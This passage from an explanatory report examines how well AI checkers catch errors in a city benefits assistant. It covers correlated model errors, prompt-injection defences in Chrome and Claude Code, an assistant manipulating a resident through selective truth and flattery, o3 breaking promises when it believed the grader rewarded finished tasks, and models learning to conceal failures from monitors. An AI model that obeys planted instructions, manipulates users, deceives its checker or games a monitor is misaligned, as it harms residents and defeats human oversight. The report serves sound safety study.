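At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, while voting was right on 84.3%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively have the knowledge to answer the questions and that voting fails to recover it. The 98.4% figure is weak evidence for this because, with four options per question, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time. The gap between the two figures is therefore a poor guide to how much a better way of combining the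 answers could gain.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied the cases in which every model is wrong, so no vote, router or cascade that selects one of their answers can be right. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition maths problems that require a written answer. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model that used the correlation between every pair of models predicted only 2.3%, which again shows that pairwise correlations can understate how often all the models are wrong together.

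Chen also took graduate-level science questions from a multiple-choice test and asked them without the options. Every model was wrong on 12.7% of these questions. The multiple-choice version had largely hidden such failures because, with 67 models and a short list of options, some model will usually pick the right one by chance. A panel of five AI judges marked the written answers, so the 12.7% is less certain than a score from a fixed answer key.

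Multiple choice can also make models look too similar. On Helm, two models that are both wrong have only three wrong options to choose from, but in free text they might give two different deadlines, and a cross-check would detect the difference. A test can therefore overstate or understate shared errors, depending on what it counts. Multiple choice can also overstate accuracy. On the Colombian benchmark's written questions, no model scored above 0.45 for factual correctness on a scale from 0 to 1, and judging written answers may be quite different from picking an option.

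Most of these figures describe models that are no longer the strongest. Kim and colleagues' leaderboards predate mid-2025, Kohli's panel included GPT-4o, and the Amazon panel included Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models make fewer errors, but a larger proportion of those errors may be shared. If each checker's miss rate fell from 10% to 5% while the correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.6, fewer bad answers would reach the public, with the share passing both checkers falling from 4.5% to 3.1%. But the second checker would catch only 38% of what the first missed, down from 55%, so adding it would help the city less.

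### Mixing model families

Developers often choose a checker from a different model family, hoping it will fail on different cases. Four studies measured how strongly models' errors correlate both within and across families.

| Study and task | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, comparing short texts | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Scarinci and colleagues, product listings | 0.53 | 0.34 |
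| Chen, mix of easier tests | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder test | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The correlation is always lower across model families than within them, but usually only slightly. The gap is largest in the Amazon study, where judges from the same family were the same model with different instructions, so its results can help a developer choose between a new prompt and a new model. With three judges, one model with three sets of instructions was right 89.9% of the time on average, and three models with one set each were right 91.8% of the time.

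In Kohli's panel, the three most similar pairs were all models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, higher than the 0.44 between OpenAI's two models. A smaller panel with only the best judge from each family had seven judges but was worth 1.93 votes, fewer than the original nine, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether mixing model families also reduces the number of errors that pass both checkers. They used 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets covering areas such as general knowledge, reading comprehension and film reviews. The researchers read each model's verdict both from the probability it gave to answering yes and from a linear probe on its activations, like the one in Anthropic's first tier.

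With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the rate of shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Part of the reason is that two of the five families had only one model each. Those models were less accurate than average and appear only in mixed pairs, which makes mixing look worse than it is. Without them, the rate still fell from 9.8% to 8.9% in the first probe and stayed at 8.4% in the second. Mixing families therefore helps by about one percentage point at best, while individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A city would learn much more by testing several candidate checkers alongside its own assistant than by going by their brand names.

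These tests also provide a direct but rough measure of whether checkers fail on different cases. With the probes, the second model rejected about 40% of the false claims that the more accurate model wrongly accepted, so about 60% of those claims got past both models. The models judged fixed claims rather than another model's answers. The researchers also switched off reasoning in the models that had it, so a checker that reasons at length might do better or worse.

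### Reading activations instead of answers

Two models might give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons, in which case a checker that reads activations could catch errors that don't show in the answers. To compare answers and probes fairly, Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the answers so that they accepted claims as often as the probes did. The table splits the shared errors into those expected from the models' miss rates if their errors were independent and the excess due to correlation.

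| What the checker reads | Expected from miss rates | Added by correlation | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Activations | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from accuracy, because the probes missed fewer false claims but their errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers (0.28 compared with 0.25). The comparison also favours the probes, since the researchers trained them on labelled claims and used the models' answers without any such training. Activations may still be useful for a checker to read, but these results give no reason to treat a probe as an independent second opinion.

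### Why models share errors

A tendency to favour one answer is among the best-supported causes of shared mistakes. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, both models in a pair accepted 30.2% of false claims, largely because the models said yes too readily. Adjusting the models' answers cut this to 13.3%. Kohli's nine judges tended instead to label two texts contradictory. That label accounted for about half of the mistakes on items that all nine got wrong, although it was correct for only a sixth of all items. A city can measure such a tendency in its own checkers and often correct it by moving the threshold for approval.

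Hard questions are another likely cause, as Eckhardt and Lee's mathematics predicts, but it is hard to say how much they explain. Kohli grouped items by how much the human labellers disagreed and found that this accounted for only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5% with finer groups. Difficulty could still explain more, because a question that people find easy may be hard for every model. Three of the ten hardest Colombian questions were hard because the models lacked information. Two depended on a government resolution that the models had not been given, and the third concerned a court ruling too recent for their training data.

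Shared training data is another plausible cause, since developers use much of the same public text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that four models gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 questions about the features of writing systems. Common sources could explain this, but the study did not trace the errors to any documents. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that models get right or wrong together, as might happen if the models all lacked the same piece of knowledge. Across 24 models, the strongest pattern beyond general skill was a preference for particular answer letters, which remained when the options were reordered. This pattern depended on one very small model, and only a weaker pattern remained without that model.

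Kim and colleagues found that models with the same company or architecture had more mistakes in common, which suggests that shared training methods and designs contribute to the overlap. But a company's models usually share data as well as methods, and comparing finished models can't separate the two. In the Colombian study, models of similar ability resembled each other more than models from the same company did. Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

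Developers also train some models on text that other models wrote, which could pass mistakes from one company's models to another's. None of these studies tested this reasonable suspicion, but one result on Helm makes it hard to rule out. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

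Some shared errors come from mistakes in the test. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same option and were marked wrong, but in six of these the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley adds that most questions were sound. However, as models improve, faulty questions could account for a larger share of their remaining "errors", which may be part of why accurate models appear so similar. For the same reason, the 17 maths problems that none of Chen's models solved would be worth checking by hand.

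### Do AI judges favour their own writing?

Several studies have reported that a model used as a judge picks its own answers too often. A model's answers may win because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the scores a judge gives its own answers with separate reference judgements of quality. It finds that writing style and the judge's later training data affect the bias. These results don't rule out the possibility that the judge can't tell which answer is right.

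Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control to test whether a judge model favors its own answers because it wrote them. They took questions on which the judge had given a wrong or inferior answer and asked it to choose between that answer and a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question. If the judge chose the bad answer just as often, its preference did not depend on having written the answer. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this control.

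The remaining bias varied in size and direction. On a general knowledge test, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers 23 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers. On news summaries, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries 18 points less often than other models' inferior summaries. Some of the larger models still showed a clear bias. Most of the models were from 2024 or earlier.

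For a public service, the 90% that disappeared may be the more worrying part. It suggests that a model that cannot answer a question often cannot recognise a wrong answer to it, whoever wrote that answer. Replacing a self-checking assistant with a checker from another company that is equally unable to answer would remove the self-preference but leave most of the missed errors.

AI judges may also favour answers from other models in their own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters* with four open families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, and never showed a judge its own text. They compared how much support a family's answers received from the judge in that family with how much the same answers received from the other three judges. Using the same answers matters because Qwen wrote the strongest ones, which made its judge look heavily biased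 on a simpler measure that compared its support for different families.

On the fairer measure, judges gave their own family's answers 6.7 percentage points more support on average, and all four families showed the effect. The wording of those answers was also more predictable to the judge. Accounting for this reduced the effect by 61%, which suggests, but does not prove, that judges favour familiar text.

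The order of the answers made an even bigger difference. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the judges picked a different winner 55.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. The judges were fairly old models running in compressed form, so current ones may be more consistent. A developer who uses a model to choose between drafts can check for this by running each comparison in both orders, and can treat a reversal as a tie.

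### Finding shared errors with opposite claims

Measuring shared errors normally requires an answer key, which a city does not have for most live questions. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial workaround. They have two models judge a claim and, separately, its opposite, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. Exactly one of the claims is true, so if both models accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, and no one needs to know which it is to detect the shared error.

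The city could ask its two checkers to judge the claims "Residents have more than 45 days to report a new job" and "Residents have 45 days or fewer to report a new job". Only one of these can be true, so a checker that accepts both has made a mistake. Suppose the city tests 100 rules with pairs like this, and both checkers accept the false claim for 10 of them. If they also both accept the true claim for 6 of those 10, the test proves 6 shared errors without anyone looking up a rule. It can't prove the other 4, because at least one checker accepts only the false claim, and that looks the same as a correct judgement.

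On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, after adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes. The test could prove error rates of at least 2% to 11%. It detected 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers, depending on the dataset and the adjustment. A result near zero doesn't show that the models are accurate, because a model that rarely contradicts itself can still be wrong. The pairs of claims also need careful writing, because if both claims in a pair are true, correct checkers will look mistaken.

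Gorbett and colleagues tried to catch the errors that the test misses by ranking the claims that both models accepted. One method sends a person the claims on which either probe was close to its threshold. In the top tenth of that ranking, 23.2% of claims were false, compared with 10.2% of all the claims both models accepted. A detector trained on known shared errors scored 0.82 on the kind of data it had seen and 0.64 on new datasets, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

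An outdated page could make both the opposite-claims test and the ranking fail. If every checker relies on its statement that residents have 90 days, each will accept "more than 45 days" and reject "45 days or fewer", possibly with high confidence.

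## Checking for manipulation and deception

The argument's second premise, that the checker has enough information to judge an answer, is harder to meet when someone is trying to mislead the checker than when an outdated page does so by accident. More material may help the checker spot a bad answer, but it can also mislead the checker.

An outsider can manipulate an AI through what it reads. Suppose the benefits assistant can also fill in forms, and a resident asks it to summarise a letter from their landlord. The letter contains a hidden instruction to change the bank account that receives the resident's allowance. An AI can also manipulate its user. An assistant instructed to keep appeals down might talk a resident out of a strong case without saying anything false. Or an AI can deceive its checker, for instance by reporting that it looked up the current rule when it did not.

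The evidence is in a different place in each case. The planted instruction is in the letter, but a checker that reads the letter is also exposed to the instruction. Manipulation of the resident may be visible only in the whole conversation. Detecting the false report requires comparing it with a record of what the assistant did.

### Planted instructions and Chrome's critic

Prompt injection works because a language model receives both the user's request and the contents of a web page as text, and cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. The risk is greatest for agents that can act, such as a browser agent that clicks and types for a person while reading pages written by strangers, including product reviews. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's main new defence, a checker called the User Alignment Critic.

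If a user asks the agent to buy a T-shirt, a planning model reads the shop's page and proposes an action, such as adding a particular shirt to the cart. Before Chrome acts, a separate model built with Gemini, called the critic, judges whether the action serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives a description of the action but does not receive the raw web page. If the critic approves, Chrome performs the action. Otherwise, the critic vetoes it and sends feedback to the planner, which tries a different plan. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

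Chrome has several protections besides the critic. A separate gate, which also receives no web content, limits the agent to websites relevant to the task. A fixed rule lets the agent generate only known public web addresses, since an invented address could carry private data to an attacker. A classifier scans each page for planted instructions while the planner works. Chrome asks the user before the agent visits a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. The agent is also supposed to pause before it pays for anything or sends a message.

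Because the critic is isolated, a planted instruction can't reach it directly. The hidden text in the landlord's letter might take over the assistant, but the critic would still have to approve the change of bank account, and the only request it has been shown is the resident's request for a summary. The isolation is incomplete because the planner has read the page and chooses the action that the critic judges.

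The drawback is that some harmful actions look ordinary without their context. If fake reviews steer the planner to a dishonest seller, the critic receives only the action of adding a T-shirt to the cart, which is what the user asked for. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context but argues that it also has a simpler job, approving or rejecting an action. This argument is persuasive when an action is unrelated to the task, but the critic may be unable to detect a harmful action that fits the task and is wrong only in its details.

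*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the critic was part of auto browse, Chrome's feature for automating tasks. Neither Google post reports how many attacks the critic stops or how many harmless actions it blocks. The limits around the critic also matter, because they determine how much damage a successful attack can do. A University of Washington study, *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), found large differences among seven browsers with AI agents. In the least restrictive cases, a malicious website that took control of the agent could use it to steal content from other sites.

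### Error rates for an isolated checker

Anthropic has published error rates for a similar checker in Claude Code, its tool for writing and running software. In auto mode, the checker replaces most requests for the user's permission. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files and pages the agent has read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that these are withheld because the files and pages may contain planted instructions, and because the agent might talk the checker into approving something, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed.

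Showing the checker less also made it more accurate, up to a point. When Anthropic added the agent's explanations and the material the agent had read, the checker became worse at spotting actions that went beyond the user's wishes. When Anthropic withheld both of these and the user's messages, the checker missed even fewer of these actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

The checker blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to the wrong place, and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

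In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. These misses cast doubt on the second premise, because the checker was given the relevant words and still misjudged them.

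Extra context can help if it comes from a source that an attacker doesn't control. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of coding work. Anthropic then gave the checker more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, and the checker's miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved checker caught about half of those the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. The city could let its checker look up the account already on file for a resident, which would reveal the attempted change without exposing the checker to the landlord's letter.

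Anthropic also commissioned a test of 72 prompt injection scenarios, each tried ten times. No attempt succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the extra safeguards, so the test is a poor measure of what the checker adds. The benefit of a safeguard is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.83% when OpenAI's automatic review was on.

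Both Chrome and Claude Code sometimes leave the decision to the user, which helps only if the user is attentive. In another of Anthropic's tests, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already seen 50 or more requests refused only about 5% of the time. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, but real Claude Code users also approve 97% of permission requests.

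Asking users for approval less often may work better. When Claude Code asks users to approve a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time, though some probably just want a different plan. This is mildly encouraging for Chrome, which asks only before steps such as payments.

### When the assistant manipulates its user

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation influences people by getting around or weakening their ability to reason. Flattery can do this by making someone less inclined to question advice, and pressure by cutting short the time to think. Selective truth does it by leaving out a fact the speaker knows would matter to the decision. An honest persuader can still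 argue for one side, as long as the aim is open and the argument doesn't depend on hiding such facts. Someone has to decide what counts as manipulation in a particular service.

Imagine the city has cut a resident's housing allowance. The resident asks the assistant whether to appeal and mentions payslips that the benefits office has never seen. The assistant replies, "Appeals usually take four months, and two in three fail." The resident says they can't afford to lose the money. The assistant answers, "You clearly manage your budget with care. If you accept the decision today, your next payment will arrive on Friday," and the resident accepts.

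In this example, everything the assistant said about appeals and payments is true, but it didn't mention that most appeals with new payslips succeed, or that the payment would have arrived on Friday even if the resident had appealed. A checker that compared each statement with the city's records would still approve the whole conversation.

To catch the manipulation, a checker would need to read the conversation from the start, because the omission matters only in light of the payslips. It would also need the rules and statistics on appeals to know what the assistant had left out. The assistant's instructions would help too, in case someone had told it to discourage appeals. A single omission could still be an accident, so the city would need to check across many conversations whether residents with strong cases tend to give up after using the assistant. That would mean keeping and analysing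 private conversations about people's money, which is also risky.

These needs conflict with the design of Chrome's critic. Shielding a checker from the assistant's words prevents those words from influencing it, but a checker has to read them to detect this kind of manipulation. A city worried about both planted instructions and manipulation of residents probably needs two checkers, one that sees the assistant's words and one that doesn't.

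### How persuasive and flattering chatbots are

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults. The models tried to move people towards an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. With GPT-4o, a conversation was 41% more persuasive than a short written message, and with GPT-4.5 it was 52% more persuasive. A month after one of the experiments, more than a third of the effect remained.

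The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 for models given a basic instruction to be persuasive. Personalizing the conversation added less than half a point. Overall, 81% of the models' factual claims were rated accurate, but models tended to be less accurate in the more persuasive settings. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were rated accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions.

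Removing false claims with a fact-checker probably wouldn't solve the problem, because those claims don't appear to have added much to the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it became less accurate and no more persuasive. They also estimated that a model using the most persuasive combination of methods would make 22.1 factual claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. If a perfect fact-checker removed the inaccurate ones, more than 15 would remain, over three times the number of accurate claims in an average conversation.

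The experiments measured persuasion, which isn't always manipulation. A benefits assistant should give people plenty of accurate information, and some of them should change their minds as a result. But checking whether each claim is accurate can't show whether the assistant selected its facts fairly or to favor one side.

Akbulut and colleagues looked for manipulation more directly, in experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants read cards that favoured one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. Others discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which was given a hidden goal. The model was told to use manipulative tactics in one version, while in the other it was given no such instruction and was told not to deceive anyone.

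An AI judge then searched the public policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Both versions changed more minds about public policy than the cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. Manipulative instructions made some difference in finance and health.

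Conversations that appealed to fear or guilt were, if anything, less likely to change people's minds. A checker that counted manipulative tactics might therefore block clumsy attempts that put people off and approve smoother ones that work. The eight tactics don't include flattery or selective truth, so this judge could easily have approved the conversation about the appeal.

*CogManip* (2026) uses a broader list of 15 strategies and scores whole conversations. Thirteen models took part in 13,000 four-turn dialogues with another model playing the user. AI judges scored the dialogues, and people annotated 300 of them. Such a test can show whether an AI judge recognises what people would call manipulation, but not whether the manipulation would have worked on a person, because the user is simulated. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) similarly notes that most tests for detecting manipulation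 have no connection to real changes in human behaviour. We therefore still know little about how well models can detect manipulation that changes what people do.

Flattery is especially hard to catch through complaints because people like it. In the live-chat experiment of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people talked to a chatbot about a personal conflict. Those who got flattering replies rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right and about half a point lower on willingness to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies more highly, trusted the chatbot more and were more likely to want to use it again. A city that judged its assistant by user satisfaction could end up rewarding it for flattering residents.

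### Debate before human judges

The main appeal of having two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge is that each has a reason to bring up facts the other leaves out, whereas a single persuasive adviser can choose which facts the judge hears. The earlier experiments on debate between models tested whether the models reached better answers among themselves, not whether debate helps a human judge.

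In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged disputed claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against a claim over three rounds. In others, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random. Judges could ask questions in both kinds of session.

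| Sessions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single adviser, all judges | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Single adviser, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Single adviser, sceptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% |

When the single adviser argued against a judge who had started with the right answer, the judge ended up with the wrong one about half the time.

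The comparison puts the single adviser at a disadvantage, though, because it argued for the wrong answer in about half of the sessions, while a real assistant would usually try to be right. Rahman and colleagues found that judges ended up correct in about 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. At those rates, an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would leave people better informed than the debate did. Debate is therefore most useful when nobody knows whether to trust the adviser, or when the adviser may have a reason to mislead.

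Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger study with 507 people and a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. Participants answered two-choice questions about unfamiliar science and technology. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single adviser changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks because that group started below chance, so guessing again at random would have raised its accuracy to about 50%.

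Combining several people's judgements helped more. When Carro and colleagues had people who had read the debate vote, and gave confident answers more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before answering again did not improve accuracy further. Individual judgements were more reliable when people were confident, so a service could act on the confident ones and pass the rest to someone else.

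Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance. Many of these judges could already answer the questions correctly without debate, so debate could do little to improve their accuracy but could still lead them to change correct answers to wrong ones.

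In panels made up of copies of one model, discussion was also more likely to move an outnumbered judge away from the right answer than toward it. Carro and colleagues gave some copies a correct general belief about the topic and others a false one, then let them discuss each debate. In panels of three, outnumbered judges with the correct belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while those with the false belief adopted it 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, outnumbered judges gave up the right answer 18.7% of the time and adopted it 25.8% of the time. The different models also had different personas, so the improvement may not have come from using different models. Going from three judges to seven did not reliably help either type of panel.

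In the benefits service, debate is probably best used to help a caseworker with a disputed appeal. One AI could argue that the resident should appeal and another that they shouldn't, so the payslips would be hard to leave out. Rahman and colleagues' sessions took about 11 minutes each, which is reasonable for an appeal but far too long for 1,000 routine answers a day.

### When the assistant deceives its checker

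A model could behave well because it has learned to do what its developers want, or because it has learned to please whatever is judging it. The two look the same as long as the judge rewards the right behaviour. But a model that aims to please its checker may behave worse where the checker can't see.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores what the model does, and the model becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that scores well.

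The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One set of documents portrayed OpenAI's grader as rewarding finished tasks regardless of how they were done, and the company's leadership as wanting honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents described only the preferences and never showed a model acting on them, so that the copies couldn't imitate an example.

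Each copy then worked on a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. It could keep the promise or break it to finish the task. The table shows how often the copies broke their promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader believed to reward finishing the task | Grader believed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

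The late version's honesty depended far more than the early version's on what it believed the grader wanted. If both versions believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late one would look more trustworthy. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second test, which gave the model a reason to falsify reports.

They also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader when its preference conflicted with that of users or the company's leadership. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents.

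The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the researchers had to implant the beliefs. A finished product with safety training might behave differently. But Højmark and colleagues' definition of a grader includes a monitor that watches a model in use, so the finding is directly relevant to checkers. If the benefits assistant had this tendency, a sample of answers that it expected the city to check would be a poor guide to its other answers. A first-line system and a checker that are both AI models might also collude by approving each other's bad work.

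### Training against a checker

The checker has already labelled thousands of answers, so developers have an obvious reason to train the assistant on those labels. But this training rewards the assistant for any answer the checker approves, including answers with mistakes that the checker doesn't notice.

In the original benefits example, the assistant gave 50 wrong answers a day, of which the checker stopped 40 and missed 10. Suppose that training on the verdicts removes 36 of the 40 mistakes the checker can recognise and none of the 10 it misses. The assistant now gives 14 wrong answers a day, and the checker stops 4 of them. The checker's catch rate has fallen from 80% to 29%, and 10 wrong answers a day still reach residents.

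The outcome is worse if the training also encourages mistakes that the checker approves. If these rise from 10 to 20, the checker still stops only 4 wrong answers, so its log shows a tenfold improvement even though twice as many residents get a wrong answer. This can happen without anyone intending it, and without the assistant having any concept of a checker, because training has moved the assistant's mistakes to where the checker is weakest. That also undermines the first premise, that the assistant and the checker fail on different cases.

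*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that training with a lie detector can make a model more honest or better at avoiding detection. The detector in that study responded mainly to whether a statement was true, but also somewhat to superficial features. The more a checker responds to such features, the more an assistant can score better without becoming more honest. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), a model trained under pressure from a monitor learned to conceal its failures, and further training only partly restored the monitor's usefulness.

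The city could keep one checker, or a set of answers reviewed by caseworkers, out of training and use it only to measure results. This protection also weakens if the developers keep adjusting the assistant until the reserved checker approves. Trying 20 sets of instructions and keeping the one that draws the fewest objections from that checker is a mild form of training, even though the model itself never changes. The chosen instructions may produce better answers or just more of the mistakes that the checker misses, and the city would need new cases reviewed by caseworkers to find out which.

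## How to make checkers fail on different cases

The city can reduce the number of wrong answers that get past both the assistant and its checker by lowering the checker's own miss rate or by lowering the correlation between the checker's misses and the assistant's errors. Choosing a checker from another model family lowers that correlation a little. Changing the information the checker uses can lower it more.

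### Separate evidence

Before a company pays a supplier's invoice, its accounts department checks it against the purchase order, which records what the company asked for, and the delivery note, which records what arrived. If the invoice is for 100 chairs and the other two documents list 80, the company doesn't pay. Comparing the documents takes no more skill than reading the invoice alone. The comparison works because different people produced the three documents, so one mistake or one dishonest supplier rarely affects them all.

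The city could let its assistant answer from the public web pages while the checker uses the caseworkers' rulebook. An outdated page would then mislead only the assistant. In the earlier panel of three checkers, 10 of every 100 bad drafts repeated an error from a page that all three consulted, so all 10 passed. Suppose one checker switches to the rulebook and still misses 20% of bad drafts, whatever caused them. Only about 2 of those 10 drafts now pass, and the share of released answers that are bad falls from 1.3% to 0.3%. The checker's miss rate is unchanged, so the whole improvement comes from lower correlation between the checkers' misses.

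*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) reports that, at equal safety, a payment-approval rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4%.

Two records that look separate may share a source. If city staff copied both the web page and the rulebook from the same mistaken memo, both will contain the same error and the checker won't catch it. For some questions there is no second record. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests models on questions about SNAP, the American food assistance programme, and marks the answers against criteria that policy experts validated. The models did badly on matters such as rescheduling a missed interview, because the answer depends on the local office, which often doesn't publish its procedure.

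Web access is also a weak substitute for the right document. In Vals AI's June 2026 comparison, web search raised the average score from 28.2% to 32.7%, while letting models ask follow-up questions raised it to 52.7%. Newer models do better, and the leader in October scored 76.9% with both. These models were answering questions rather than checking answers, but the large gain from follow-up questions suggests that much of the missing evidence is about the person asking. A checker with the resident's file might therefore catch more errors than one with another copy of the rules.

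### How much a source helps

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example of an error that is invisible in the answer itself. A user asked an AI assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it couldn't determine the cost from them. An AI judge that read only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also read the passages, it noticed that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

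Kumar and colleagues also tested three judges on claims with known labels. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 50%. The judges scored 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. Access to the source made far more difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. In another test, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text.

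This is good evidence that a source lowers a checker's miss rate, but not that it lowers correlation, because the answer had to follow that same source. A checker that reads the same web page as the assistant can catch the assistant misreading 30 days as 90, but not an error in the page. The correlation may even rise, because when the checker catches the misreadings, errors in the page make up a larger share of what it misses.

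The benefit can be much larger when someone has already checked the claim. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked 15 models to rate claims by politicians and social media users. The fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated the claims on a six-point scale. Without help, the standard models' F1 scores were roughly 0.1 to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. Summaries of PolitiFact's articles raised the best score to 0.90, and the average improvement across all models was 233%. Web search helped less consistently. It raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's models did worse with it.

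However, each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the search tool put the right summary among its top three results 96% of the time, so a model could do well by finding the summary and copying the verdict. The experiment therefore shows much more about how well models look up a settled answer than about how well they weigh evidence. Lookup is still useful for a benefits service, because caseworkers could write and approve answers to the most common questions.

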